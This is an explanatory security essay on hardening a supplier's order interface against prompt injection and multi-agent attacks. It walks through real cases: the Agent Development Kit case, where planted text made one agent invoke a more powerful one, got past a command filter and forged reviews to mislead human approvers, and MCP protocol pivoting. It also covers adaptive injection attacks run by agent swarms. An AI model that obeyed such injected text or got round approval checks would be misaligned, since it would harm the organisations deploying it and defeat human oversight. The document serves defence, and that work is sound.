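Some evidence suggests that training helps. In the study by Triedman and colleagues, the older injection texts almost never worked, and GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when the user asked for it directly. In the chat test by Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time against OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-oss models, but 17% to 52% of the time against the GPT-5 family, which had additional safety mechanisms. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also recognised and refused several attempts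 to misuse them.

Ye and colleagues think this resistance comes mostly from memorising known attacks. A model that has learned to reject requests to upload secret files may reject them in any web page, but it hasn't learned that the page has no authority to give commands. A new type of request could therefore succeed. They add that a model that becomes wary of all upload requests will also refuse some from its owner. Their probes support the memorisation explanation for the open models they examined. The evidence doesn't rule out that a different form of training, or a model that marks the source of every token internally, could separate roles properly, and the researchers call for work on this.

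A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a system safer. In the Crew AI tests by Triedman and colleagues, one attack tried to collect a user's personal details and send them away. When the attack came through a local file, it succeeded in 51% of runs on average with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and in about 33% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that a better orchestrator carries out multi-step attacks more reliably, just as it does honest tasks. The comparison covers only two models, both from 2024, so it may not apply to later ones that had more training against injection.

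A hostile note has some chance of fooling even a very resistant model, and attackers can try again with different wording. If each note had a 1% chance of success, a buyer who sent 300 could expect about three to work. Whether this matters depends on what the model can do. A mistaken gate code wastes an hour of a driver's time, and the supplier may reasonably rely on training alone to prevent it. A changed price list could lose the supplier far more money than a new menu or a second model would cost.

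The supplier probably handles notes best by offering buyers the menu first and using a well-trained model, without tools, for those who need to write something else. Training reduces how often the model picks the wrong instruction, and the list limits any wrong choice to the instructions on it.

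## Limiting what a valid message can do

The supplier also has to limit what a valid message can cause, because a stranger who takes over a customer's buying agent can send valid orders. The stranger could order 999 of the supplier's most expensive bearings. Every field would follow the grammar, the item would be in the catalogue, and the customer's key would be genuine, so the parser would be correct to accept the order. The supplier would then send out goods that the customer would refuse to pay for.

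### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that a company let its customers use on a shared machine. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. That customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

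A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In Hardy's case, the operating system checked which program was making the request, but not whom the program was acting for. The case involved no memory error or malformed input.

The supplier's accounts agent is in the same position when a hostile note leads the orchestrator to ask it for staff prices. It can confirm that the request came from the orchestrator, but not whose instructions the orchestrator is following.

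This happens because authority depends on the sender. Instead, each request could carry its own permission. For example, the sales manager could issue a token that allows one price change for one customer, and the accounts agent could refuse any request without such a token. Security researchers call this kind of permission a capability. The orchestrator can pass on a token but can't create one, so an attacker who fools the orchestrator still needs a valid token. In Hardy's case, the customer would have had to give the compiler the right to write to the billing file, a right the customer didn't have.

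Capabilities can fail too. An orchestrator that stores many tokens can become a confused deputy again if the text of a note influences which one it uses. Anyone who copies a token may also be able to use it, so tokens should expire quickly and work only once.

### The Agent Development Kit case

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a confused deputy in the public GitHub repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. Lisichkin found it for the company Pillar Security. Anyone on GitHub can propose a change to the repository's code. One agent read these proposals, labelled them and wrote comments. A more powerful agent reviewed code and carried out other requests, but only when a trusted contributor posted a comment that began with that agent's name.

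The agent that read proposals posted its comments from an ordinary user account with trusted contributor status. A stranger could therefore hide an instruction in a proposal that made this agent post a comment beginning with the powerful agent's name. The powerful agent would then carry out the rest of the comment. The check on the sender worked as intended, but the request came from the stranger.

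Lisichkin tested this on a copy of the set-up with his own accounts. The reading agent ignored his first attempts but followed an instruction he presented as a routine step under the project's rules. Google's developers had connected the powerful agent to a limited set of GitHub tools, but a missing setting also let it run any command on its machine, including one that revealed its access token. The token couldn't change code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. An attacker could therefore have forged a record of a review approving a malicious change.

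Within days of the discovery, Google's developers added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed problems that the public reported, and the other wrote code to fix a problem when a trusted contributor asked. The analysing agent posted from the trusted account, so a stranger could use it to start the other one. A filter let the code-writing agent run only commands that began with "git" or "gh", two tools for managing code, and blocked certain special characters. But git can start other programs, and the filter didn't check the files that the agent wrote. An attacker could have reached the trusted account's long-lived token and a key to Google's cloud services. The filter's input language was simple, but its designers had not limited what the permitted commands could do.

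Google hardened the repository after the report on the original pair of agents but paid no reward, because a person still had to accept any malicious change. It also considered the later flaw's impact reduced because code passes through another internal review. This reasoning is sound for the code, but the forged record was meant to deceive the person who accepts changes, and the internal review doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen cloud key.

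Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. That claim is hard to verify, and Lisichkin reports no real attack that used the technique. However, another researcher had already got the reading agent on the live repository to post text of their choice.

*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) had described a different case in May. A stranger could compromise the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, by filing a public report of a problem. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. A single agent both read the stranger's text and ran where it could reach secrets. In the Agent Development Kit repository, the developers had given these jobs to different agents, but one agent could still start the other.

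### Protocol pivoting

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin uses the term protocol pivoting for attacks that cross from one agent protocol to another. His paper *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes four steps. In the supplier's case, a delivery note with a hidden instruction reaches an agent. The agent uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service, such as the stock database. It then passes a task through A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task because of where it came from. The second agent then negotiates with an outside courier under the first agent's identity. According to the news site Infobae, researchers warn that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

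Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations fixed a related flaw, server-side request forgery, after Syed told them about it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An MCP server with this flaw sends requests to web addresses it receives from an agent without checking where they lead. Anyone who can steer the agent can use the server to reach systems inside the organisation's network.

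Google's flaw, in a tool that connects agents to databases, had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It also guards against domain names that point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects. JPMorgan had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked addresses against an approved list and another that fetched anything. Syed rated this flaw as medium. A French report, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, describes another flaw, at the security company Rapid7, which had a score of 2.7 and was fixed by Rapid7 in September 2026. According to Syed, five US federal servers still had unresolved flaws in early October.

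These repairs are fairly good evidence that the flaw is common, although many of the details come from Syed himself. They are weaker evidence for protocol pivoting as a whole, because request forgery is only one of its four steps. Syed's June draft reports tests on artificial servers and does not claim validation on production systems.

The term "protocol pivoting" draws attention to the points where one agent hands work to another. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, and he is right about how the attack starts. Request forgery is an old problem too. But a defender can stop the attack at the handoff even if the model remains vulnerable to injection. An agent that requires a separate permission for each task is much less exposed when the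 agent before it has followed injected instructions.

Companies have to build most of these checks themselves. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 shifts enforcement from the protocol to the endpoints and developers.

### Separate identities and narrow permissions

Each of the supplier's agents should have its own account and keys. Lisichkin advises against giving agents human users' accounts or long-lived tokens with broad permissions. With separate accounts, the supplier can also see which agent did what and block one without stopping the others.

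The permissions should depend on the type of message as well as the agent. For the orders, they might look like this:

| Message | What the program handling it may do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Stock question | Read the stock level of one item | A valid customer key |
| Order | Reserve goods and send them to the address on file | A customer key and enough remaining allowance |
| Cancellation | Release the goods from one order | The key of the customer who placed that order |
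| New delivery address | Save the address as a proposal | Confirmation from the customer before anyone uses it |
| Price change | Change one price | A token from the sales manager |

The database should enforce these rules, not the agents. If the program that handles orders uses a database account that can't write to the price list, an attacker who takes over the program can't change prices directly.

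Process isolation limits what a hijacked program can reach outside the database. The model that reads delivery notes can run in its own process, with no keys and no access to the network or other customers' files. Programs that need the network should be able to contact only the addresses their job requires. Syed recommends enforcing this in the operating system or the container around the program, so that the restriction still works if the program's own checks fail.

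The supplier can do all this without the buyer's help, but it can't isolate the buyer's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The available controls, and who can apply them, depend on the type of system. A supplier with a contract could require each buyer to set a spending limit on the buyer's own agent. It has no such agreement with strangers on the open internet, so it has to rely more on its own limits.

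### Caps on orders and resources

Suppose the supplier accepts at most 50 units per order and 10 orders per customer per day. If *n* is the number of orders it accepts from one customer in a day, and *uᵢ* is the number of units in order *i*, then

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ 50n ≤ 50 × 10 = 500.

A hostile buyer can therefore cause the loss of at most 500 units a day, whatever its messages contain. This limit holds even if the buyer is lying, someone has hijacked its agent, or an injection succeeds against a language model. It does require that every shipment pass through the code that enforces the caps, and that no message can change the caps or the count.

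The supplier also has to define "a day" and "a customer" carefully. If the count resets at midnight, a buyer can place ten orders just before midnight and ten just after, getting 1,000 units within minutes. Counting the orders in the previous 24 hours prevents this. If the cap applies to each agent, a customer with twenty agents can order 10,000 units, so it should apply to the customer's account. An attacker may open twenty accounts instead, which is a reason to give new accounts smaller allowances and cap their combined total.

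Two copies of the order program might also read the count at the same moment, both find nine earlier orders, and both accept another. The database should check and increase the count in a single operation, so only one order goes through.

A cap on units doesn't limit the value of the loss very well, because 500 bearings at €12 each cost €6,000, but 500 units of a €900 item cost €450,000. The supplier can add a daily limit of, say, €10,000 per customer. It should also consider how long an attack could go unnoticed, because in three days the buyer could order 1,500 units or €30,000 worth of goods, whichever limit it reached first.

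Other resources need limits too, including processor time, storage, the size of error logs and the number of notes that staff have to read. Rejected messages should count towards a separate limit, because a buyer who sends a million invalid orders still uses the parser without placing any orders.

Caps can delay legitimate orders. An honest customer may urgently need 999 bearings, and someone who hijacks a buying agent can use up its ten orders with junk, forcing the real orders to wait until the next day. Employees should be able to raise a limit after speaking to the customer, but the ordering agent shouldn't have that power.

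### Confirmation for irreversible acts

The supplier can correct a wrong stock reservation in seconds, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong bank account. It should therefore require confirmation for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as paying a refund, deleting records, changing a delivery address or shipping an unusually large order.

If the buying agent can confirm its own order, the confirmation adds no protection, because an attacker who controls the agent can confirm the order too. The confirmation request should go to a person at the customer's company through a channel the agent can't use. The request should show the item, quantity, price and address from the parsed order, not a language model's summary.

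The forged reviews in the Agent Development Kit case show how an attacker can get around human approval without faking the approval itself. The person approves a bad change because the forged reviews make it look as if others have already checked it. The supplier should keep its approval records where no agent can write to them, and each approval should apply to one exact order. If the quantity changes afterwards, the order needs a new approval.

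People who receive fifty approval requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. The supplier can reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. For example, it could hold large orders for two hours before loading the van, and send the customer's staff a notice with a way to cancel. This is less safe than requiring approval, because the staff might not read the notice in time, but it interrupts them less.

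### Restoring a compromised agent

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the supplier needs a way to return an agent to a known good state. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Stop the agent and cancel all its keys and tokens.
2. Copy its memory, files and logs for investigation.
3. Rebuild the agent on a clean machine from a trusted copy of its code.
4. Restore its data from before the attack, then add the genuine orders that arrived later.
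5. Issue new keys and reconnect the agent with lower caps for a few days.

Deleting an agent doesn't revoke its permissions. In the Agent Development Kit case, Lisichkin noted on 2 July that Google had removed the affected automation but that the trusted account's token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

Restoring the data is usually the hardest part, because the attack may have begun long before anyone noticed it. A hostile sentence in the customer file could be in six months of backups. Staff can check fields with fixed options against other records, but they may have to delete free-text remarks. To recover orders placed after the backup, the supplier needs a log that the agent can add to but not edit. The supplier should run the logged orders through the parser and the caps again, and an employee should compare them with the customers' own records, since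 some of the orders may be part of the attack.

The supplier should practise restoring the agent before it has to do so for real. It could plant a harmless false price and an extra access key in a test copy of the agent, then check whether staff who don't know about them remove both during the restoration. The exercise also shows how long the restoration takes. If it takes two days, the supplier needs another way to accept orders in the meantime.

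### What formal work can prove

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues apply a method from cryptography to access control for agents. Cryptographers often define security using a game against an attacker whose abilities they specify. A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage in the game.

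Villa and colleagues represent an AI system as two algorithms, one that learns a model from data and one that uses the model to turn a prompt into a result. Each version of their security game specifies whether the attacker can see the model, tamper with the training data or insert text into the prompt. A condition called φ determines whether a result is acceptable, and the attacker tries to make the system produce one that isn't. The system must also satisfy completeness, which means it behaves as expected when nobody attacks it. Without that requirement, an agent that refused every order could count as secure.

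The condition φ can combine several smaller ones. For the supplier, φ₁ might require that the customer wants the goods, and φ₂ that the order stays within the caps. Villa and colleagues prove that designers can divide a system into modules that handle such conditions separately and still draw sound conclusions about the whole system. This supports the common practice of putting a filter after a language model, so that the filter can guarantee that orders stay within the caps even if the model can't.

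The proof assumes that φ is given. A few lines of code can check φ₂, but it's impossible to be certain from an order alone whether the customer's owner wants 50 bearings. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for complex systems with many purposes. A proof about φ also covers only the abilities that the attacker has in the game. If the game allowed hostile prompts but not stolen keys, the proof wouldn't apply to the order for 999 bearings.

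They also prove that the current approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. They recommend leaving private data out of the training set, or restricting access to a model trained on it. A supplier that trains one model on all its customers' orders therefore shouldn't expect each customer's orders to stay secret from the others.

Code verification tools can prove narrower facts about real programs. The access gate built with EverParse, for example, has a proof that its code applies a policy correctly. A similar proof for the caps would rule out mistakes in the counting code, but the supplier would still have to ensure that no other program could send out goods.

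### Whether isolation makes input restriction unnecessary

If isolation and narrow permissions work, the supplier might wonder why it also needs a grammar. An attacker who takes over a process with no keys, network access or valuable data gains very little. Isolation also protects against faults that no grammar would prevent, such as those in Dullien's linked lists, where every message was valid. The supplier can also isolate an old program without rewriting its parser.

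An isolated agent still has to communicate to be useful. The note reader has to send its result to the program that books vans, and an attacker who controls the note reader also controls that result. In the Agent Development Kit case, the agents ran in separate workflows, and the attack crossed between them in an ordinary comment. According to the news outlet РБК-Україна, Pillar's experts concluded that isolating the environments agents run in is no longer enough, and that each agent also needs its own limited identity.

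An agent with a limited identity can still send harmful messages to other agents, so the protection from isolating it depends largely on what the receiving program accepts. If the isolated note reader is allowed to return only one of the sixteen standard instructions, the program that books vans can check the answer completely. If the note reader is allowed to return a paragraph that another language model reads, an attacker who controls the note reader can use the paragraph to attack that model, which may have more authority.

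Restricting input without isolating anything is also risky. The filter in the Agent Development Kit repository accepted only a small set of commands, but the program behind it could read valuable keys. If the supplier has time for only one improvement, it should probably remove permissions that an agent doesn't need, because this limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. The supplier still needs a grammar wherever a process with less authority sends messages to one with more.

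## Judging whether an interface is safe enough

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the finished order interface might receive a proof about the parser, a log of random tests, a report from hired attackers and a record of two years without an incident. Even if all of this evidence is accurate, it may not show what a hostile buyer could do.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing rarely can, but only for the property being proved and the part of the system being modelled. CBCL's model left out the everyday Rust program.

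kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of such a boundary. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in the language Lean. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't know about the proofs, and let it attack the code. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the Lean code but two faults outside the proofs. The routine that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified, crashed on a 156-byte file that claimed an enormous size. The other fault was in the C++ software that every Lean program runs on, where an extreme size wrapped round to a small number, as in FORCEDENTRY.

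One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, but an attacker can create a file some other way. A similar theorem about orders would show that the parser correctly reads every order the supplier's software writes, but the reviewer also needs to know that the parser rejects everything outside the grammar.

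The property may also allow some harmful behavior. The company Runtime Verification proved that a parser written in Rust always returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever. That rules out memory corruption, but if the supplier's parser ran forever on one order, it could hold up all the others.

The reviewer should also rerun the proof instead of relying on a summary. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the developers of a cryptographic library listed a component as verified even though their build settings made the proof checker accept it unchecked. It also says the formal specification had differed from the official standard since its first version in 2024, so even a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification. This is one side of a dispute, and the developers have published a response. Still, a reviewer can easily search for unchecked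 steps and compare the specification with the published order format.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a tester picks 300 orders at random from some large collection, and none of them makes the program fail. Let *p* be the probability that a random order from this collection causes a failure. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

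(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

A rate of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds. Over 100 independent messages, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

To reduce this to 1%, the supplier would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that claim.

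Both calculations assume that messages arrive by chance, but a hostile buyer chooses them. The tests estimate how common failing orders are in the tester's collection. The buyer needs to find only one such order, however rare, and can then send it repeatedly. The buyer's success rate might therefore be zero for months and 100% after that. The attempts also aren't independent, because the buyer can learn from each rejection.

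This happened with FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Anthropic reports that automated tests had run one faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If those runs had been independent trials, they would have put the failure rate below about 0.00006%. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the decoder numbers the slices of each video frame, and its marker for "no slice" was also a possible slice number, 65,535. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the two never clashed in practice, but someone who knew about the clash could have caused it every time.

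The supplier's testers can improve on random sampling by testing both sides of every limit, such as quantities of 999 and 1,000 or notes of 200 and 201 characters. But in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus advises against trusting code on the basis of automated tests alone in systems that need high assurance.

### Hired attackers and quiet records

Skilled attackers choose their inputs much as a hostile buyer would, but they mostly find the kinds of weakness they look for. A team of web specialists may spend a week on the order page and never consider the program that prints the monthly report. If they find nothing, the reviewer should ask how long they had and which parts they did not test.

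A record without incidents is harder to interpret, because the supplier usually doesn't know how many people tried to exploit the interface. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, contained an undetected flaw for 27 years that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Carlini and colleagues found it with a language model during about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. As searching gets cheaper, past years without incidents become weaker evidence that the next year will be safe. The supplier can make its own record more useful by logging malformed orders, since a record with thousands of failed attempts is better evidence of safety than one with none.

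### Adaptive attacks on injection defences

An adaptive attacker studies how a defence works and changes the attack to get around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The researchers used several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

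Two of these defences changed only the prompt, one by marking the trusted text with special symbols and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. Their success rates therefore can't be used to predict how often an ordinary hostile buyer would succeed.

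*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older fixed attacks no longer work on frontier models, and that attacks people wrote for a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker from 16 agents in teams of two. The agents shared notes and could try up to 320 texts in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if a text in a tool's output made the target model call an unrelated, harmless tool with the right values.

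Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested. When the attacking agents also ran on Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of the scenarios and all 320 in 66%. None of the other six resisted the full number of attempts in more than 10% of scenarios.

The results also show that testing with a weak attacker can mislead a reviewer. When the attacking agents ran on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, they did not succeed against Argon within 150 attempts in any of the 100 scenarios. By the earlier formula, a reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of them.

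The attackers may also have improved over time. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 13% success rate after 150 attempts would rise to about 26% after 320. The actual rate was 34%, though with only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be due to chance.

These tests were hard for the models because the attacker's goals were harmless, so a model couldn't use its knowledge of security to recognise the requests as attacks, and because the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test, they left those protections on and used an older set of scenarios, in which the attacker's goals are mostly harmful. A weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of those 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. However, harmless goals fit the supplier's problem fairly well, because a note that moves another customer's delivery to Thursday doesn't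 look dangerous.

Paul and Nandy found that combined defences reduced successful injections to 4.2%, but they did not test them against an attacker of this kind. They used a fixed set of texts and acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

### Whether LangSec reduces vulnerabilities

LangSec's supporters don't seem to have published a before-and-after measurement of its effect. Such a study might follow programs that switched to grammar-based parsers and compare how many vulnerabilities researchers found before and after the switch, with the same amount of searching. The existing evidence consists of estimates, case studies and a few large projects.

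Momot and colleagues estimate that better design would have prevented 35 of 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. This is the closest thing to a measurement, but nobody rebuilt OpenSSL to check it, and a new parser could have had its own bugs.

The largest research effort was SafeDocs, which the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2018. Its researchers simplified complicated file formats and built tools that generate parsers from machine-readable descriptions. DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) claims that using the results would "eliminate 80% of data ingest vulnerabilities", but it presents no measurement. The number matches DARPA's earlier estimate that 80% of the issues in a public database involve input validation. If the number comes from that estimate, it describes the size of the problem rather than how much of it the tools remove.

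SafeDocs produced useful work on PDF, whose specification has about 1,000 pages and relies on more than 70 other documents. DARPA (2023) reports that the researchers proposed 117 changes to remove ambiguities from the standard, of which the standards body had approved 88. They also published the first vendor-neutral, machine-readable model of PDF's data objects. Clearer rules should reduce parser differentials, but DARPA gives no figures for vulnerabilities in PDF software before and after these changes. It also claims that automatic generation cut some work from three years to one day, but doesn't explain what the work was.

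A more direct comparison comes from DNP3, a complicated protocol for industrial control systems such as power networks. LangSec reports that its supporters wrote a DNP3 parser that withstood the best random testing of the time, while other implementations did not. This is encouraging, but it concerns one protocol, and the parser's builders were advocates of the method.

WhatsApp provides the best evidence from everyday use. In 2015, a flaw called Stagefright let attackers use malicious media files to exploit Android's own software. WhatsApp couldn't repair Android, so it began checking for MP4 files that broke the format's rules and might trigger the flaw on the recipient's phone. WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2026), reports that this protected users much faster than waiting for them to update their phones. WhatsApp later rewrote the checker in Rust because it processes files from strangers. It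 also added checks for other formats, partly to prevent attacks that exploit parser differentials.

These checks now run on billions of devices, which shows that strict format checking is practical at that scale. Meta doesn't report how many attacks the checks stopped or whether successful attacks became rarer, and it acknowledges that format checks won't stop every attack. WhatsApp also looks for suspicious features, such as scripts in PDFs, even in files that follow the rules of their format.

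Reviewers can reasonably expect fewer bugs from a program that checks its whole input against a simple grammar, since this would have prevented Heartbleed and several other well-known failures. But nobody knows the size of the average benefit, so reviewers shouldn't reduce a risk estimate by any fixed percentage just because a supplier used LangSec.

### Costs and practical objections

Replacing an old parser can be expensive. Meta developed the Rust checker alongside the old C++ version, tested the two against each other and had to build support for many kinds of device. The old checker had 160,000 lines of code, not counting its tests, while the Rust one has only 90,000 even with its tests. It also performed better and used less memory. Meta doesn't report what the project cost, but the order grammar has only a few short rules, so the supplier's parser should cost far less.

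Old formats are a harder problem because many existing files break the rules. According to the PDF Association, SafeDocs research found that 20% of existing PDFs contain features beyond their stated version. A program that enforced the version number would reject one file in five, most of them probably harmless. SafeDocs responded by defining simpler subsets of a format and generating strict parsers for those. This works for a supplier that can ask buyers to send a corrected order, but less well for an archive, which usually can't ask the author of a 20-year-old document to fix it.

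Checks also take time. In their abstract for LangSec's 2026 workshop, Brady and Smith write that the overhead of validating input at every function boundary deters developers, which is the problem PAPI addresses. The delay is unlikely to matter for an order. Even the signatures and filters that Paul and Nandy tested added only 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a 4.8-second task.

A shortage of trained people may be a greater obstacle than speed. In a keynote at the same workshop, Tristan Ravitch of Amazon Web Services argued that small special-purpose languages can give developers some of the benefits of formal methods without their having to learn those methods. He added that companies still need security experts who understand where a system operates. The choice of tools also matters. Bratus notes that Hammer needs little beyond an ordinary C programming setup, whereas two other SafeDocs tools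 offer stronger guarantees but require extra software, such as the language Haskell or a proof system.

AI may make proofs easier to produce, as lean-zip suggests, but someone still has to decide what to prove. Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg said that writing specifications is the bottleneck in large projects, and reported early experiments in which language models write them. He warned of circularity when a model derives the specification from the code. If the supplier's program wrongly accepted a quantity of zero, a specification derived from it might also allow zero, and the proof would then confirm the mistake as correct behavior.

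The objection about lost flexibility is the hardest to answer, because the restrictions that stop attackers also stop honest buyers with unusual requests. The supplier can estimate how much flexibility it would lose by checking how many of last year's delivery notes would fit the sixteen standard instructions. If 98% would fit, staff can handle the rest by phone. If only 60% would, removing the note could lose more business than it saves.

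### A checklist for two order interfaces

Suppose the supplier submits two versions for approval. In the first, buyers select from the sixteen instructions and may add a gate code. The second also accepts a free-text note of up to 200 characters. A language model without tools reads the note and chooses one of the same instructions or "unclear", which sends the note to an employee. Both versions use the same parser and the same caps on units and spending.

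| Question | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Does a written grammar cover every field, length and relationship between fields? | Yes | Yes, but it accepts hostile notes as well as honest ones |
| Does the program check the whole order before acting, and reject errors instead of repairing them? | Yes | Yes |
| Do all programs that read an order interpret it the same way? | Yes, because they share a parser | Yes, except that the model may interpret a note differently from an employee |
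| Can the reviewer check what any proof covers? | Yes, for the whole format | Yes, but no proof covers the model's choice |
| Can testers try every value of each field? | Yes | No, because there are too many possible notes |
| Do adaptive attackers need to test it? | Yes, mainly the code around the parser | Yes, and again whenever the model changes |
| What could a hostile order do if every check passed it? | Take goods up to the daily cap | The same, and get the model to choose the wrong instruction or send many notes to staff |

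The first three answers should come from reading the code, because the supplier's documents may be out of date. The reviewer should also assume that strangers can reach the parser. As Bratus points out, a program has to parse a message before it can find and check the sender's key, so checking the key can't protect the parser.

Without the note, testers can try all 175,760,000 item codes while keeping the other fields fixed, then test every quantity, date, instruction and gate code the same way. At a million orders a second, this takes about three minutes. These tests would miss a fault that depends on a particular combination of fields or a sequence of orders, so the reviewer still needs to examine how the program stores orders.

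The reviewer should approve the version without the note if the code matches these answers and the database enforces the caps. A hijacked customer account could still order €10,000 of goods in a day, and the supplier has to decide whether it can afford that. An undiscovered fault in the program's memory could do more damage, so the program should also run without permission to change prices.

For the version with the note, the reviewer should assume that a determined buyer will eventually control the model's answer. Approval is still reasonable, because the buyer could have chosen any of the sixteen instructions anyway, but it should depend on three conditions: the model sees no secrets or other customers' data, ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't on the list, and the supplier limits how many notes each customer can send to staff.

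If the model that reads the notes can also book vans or change prices, the reviewer should reject the interface, even if it has passed thousands of tests. Argon failed in about a third of the scenarios when a strong attacker had 320 attempts, and a buyer with a valid key may have months to try.
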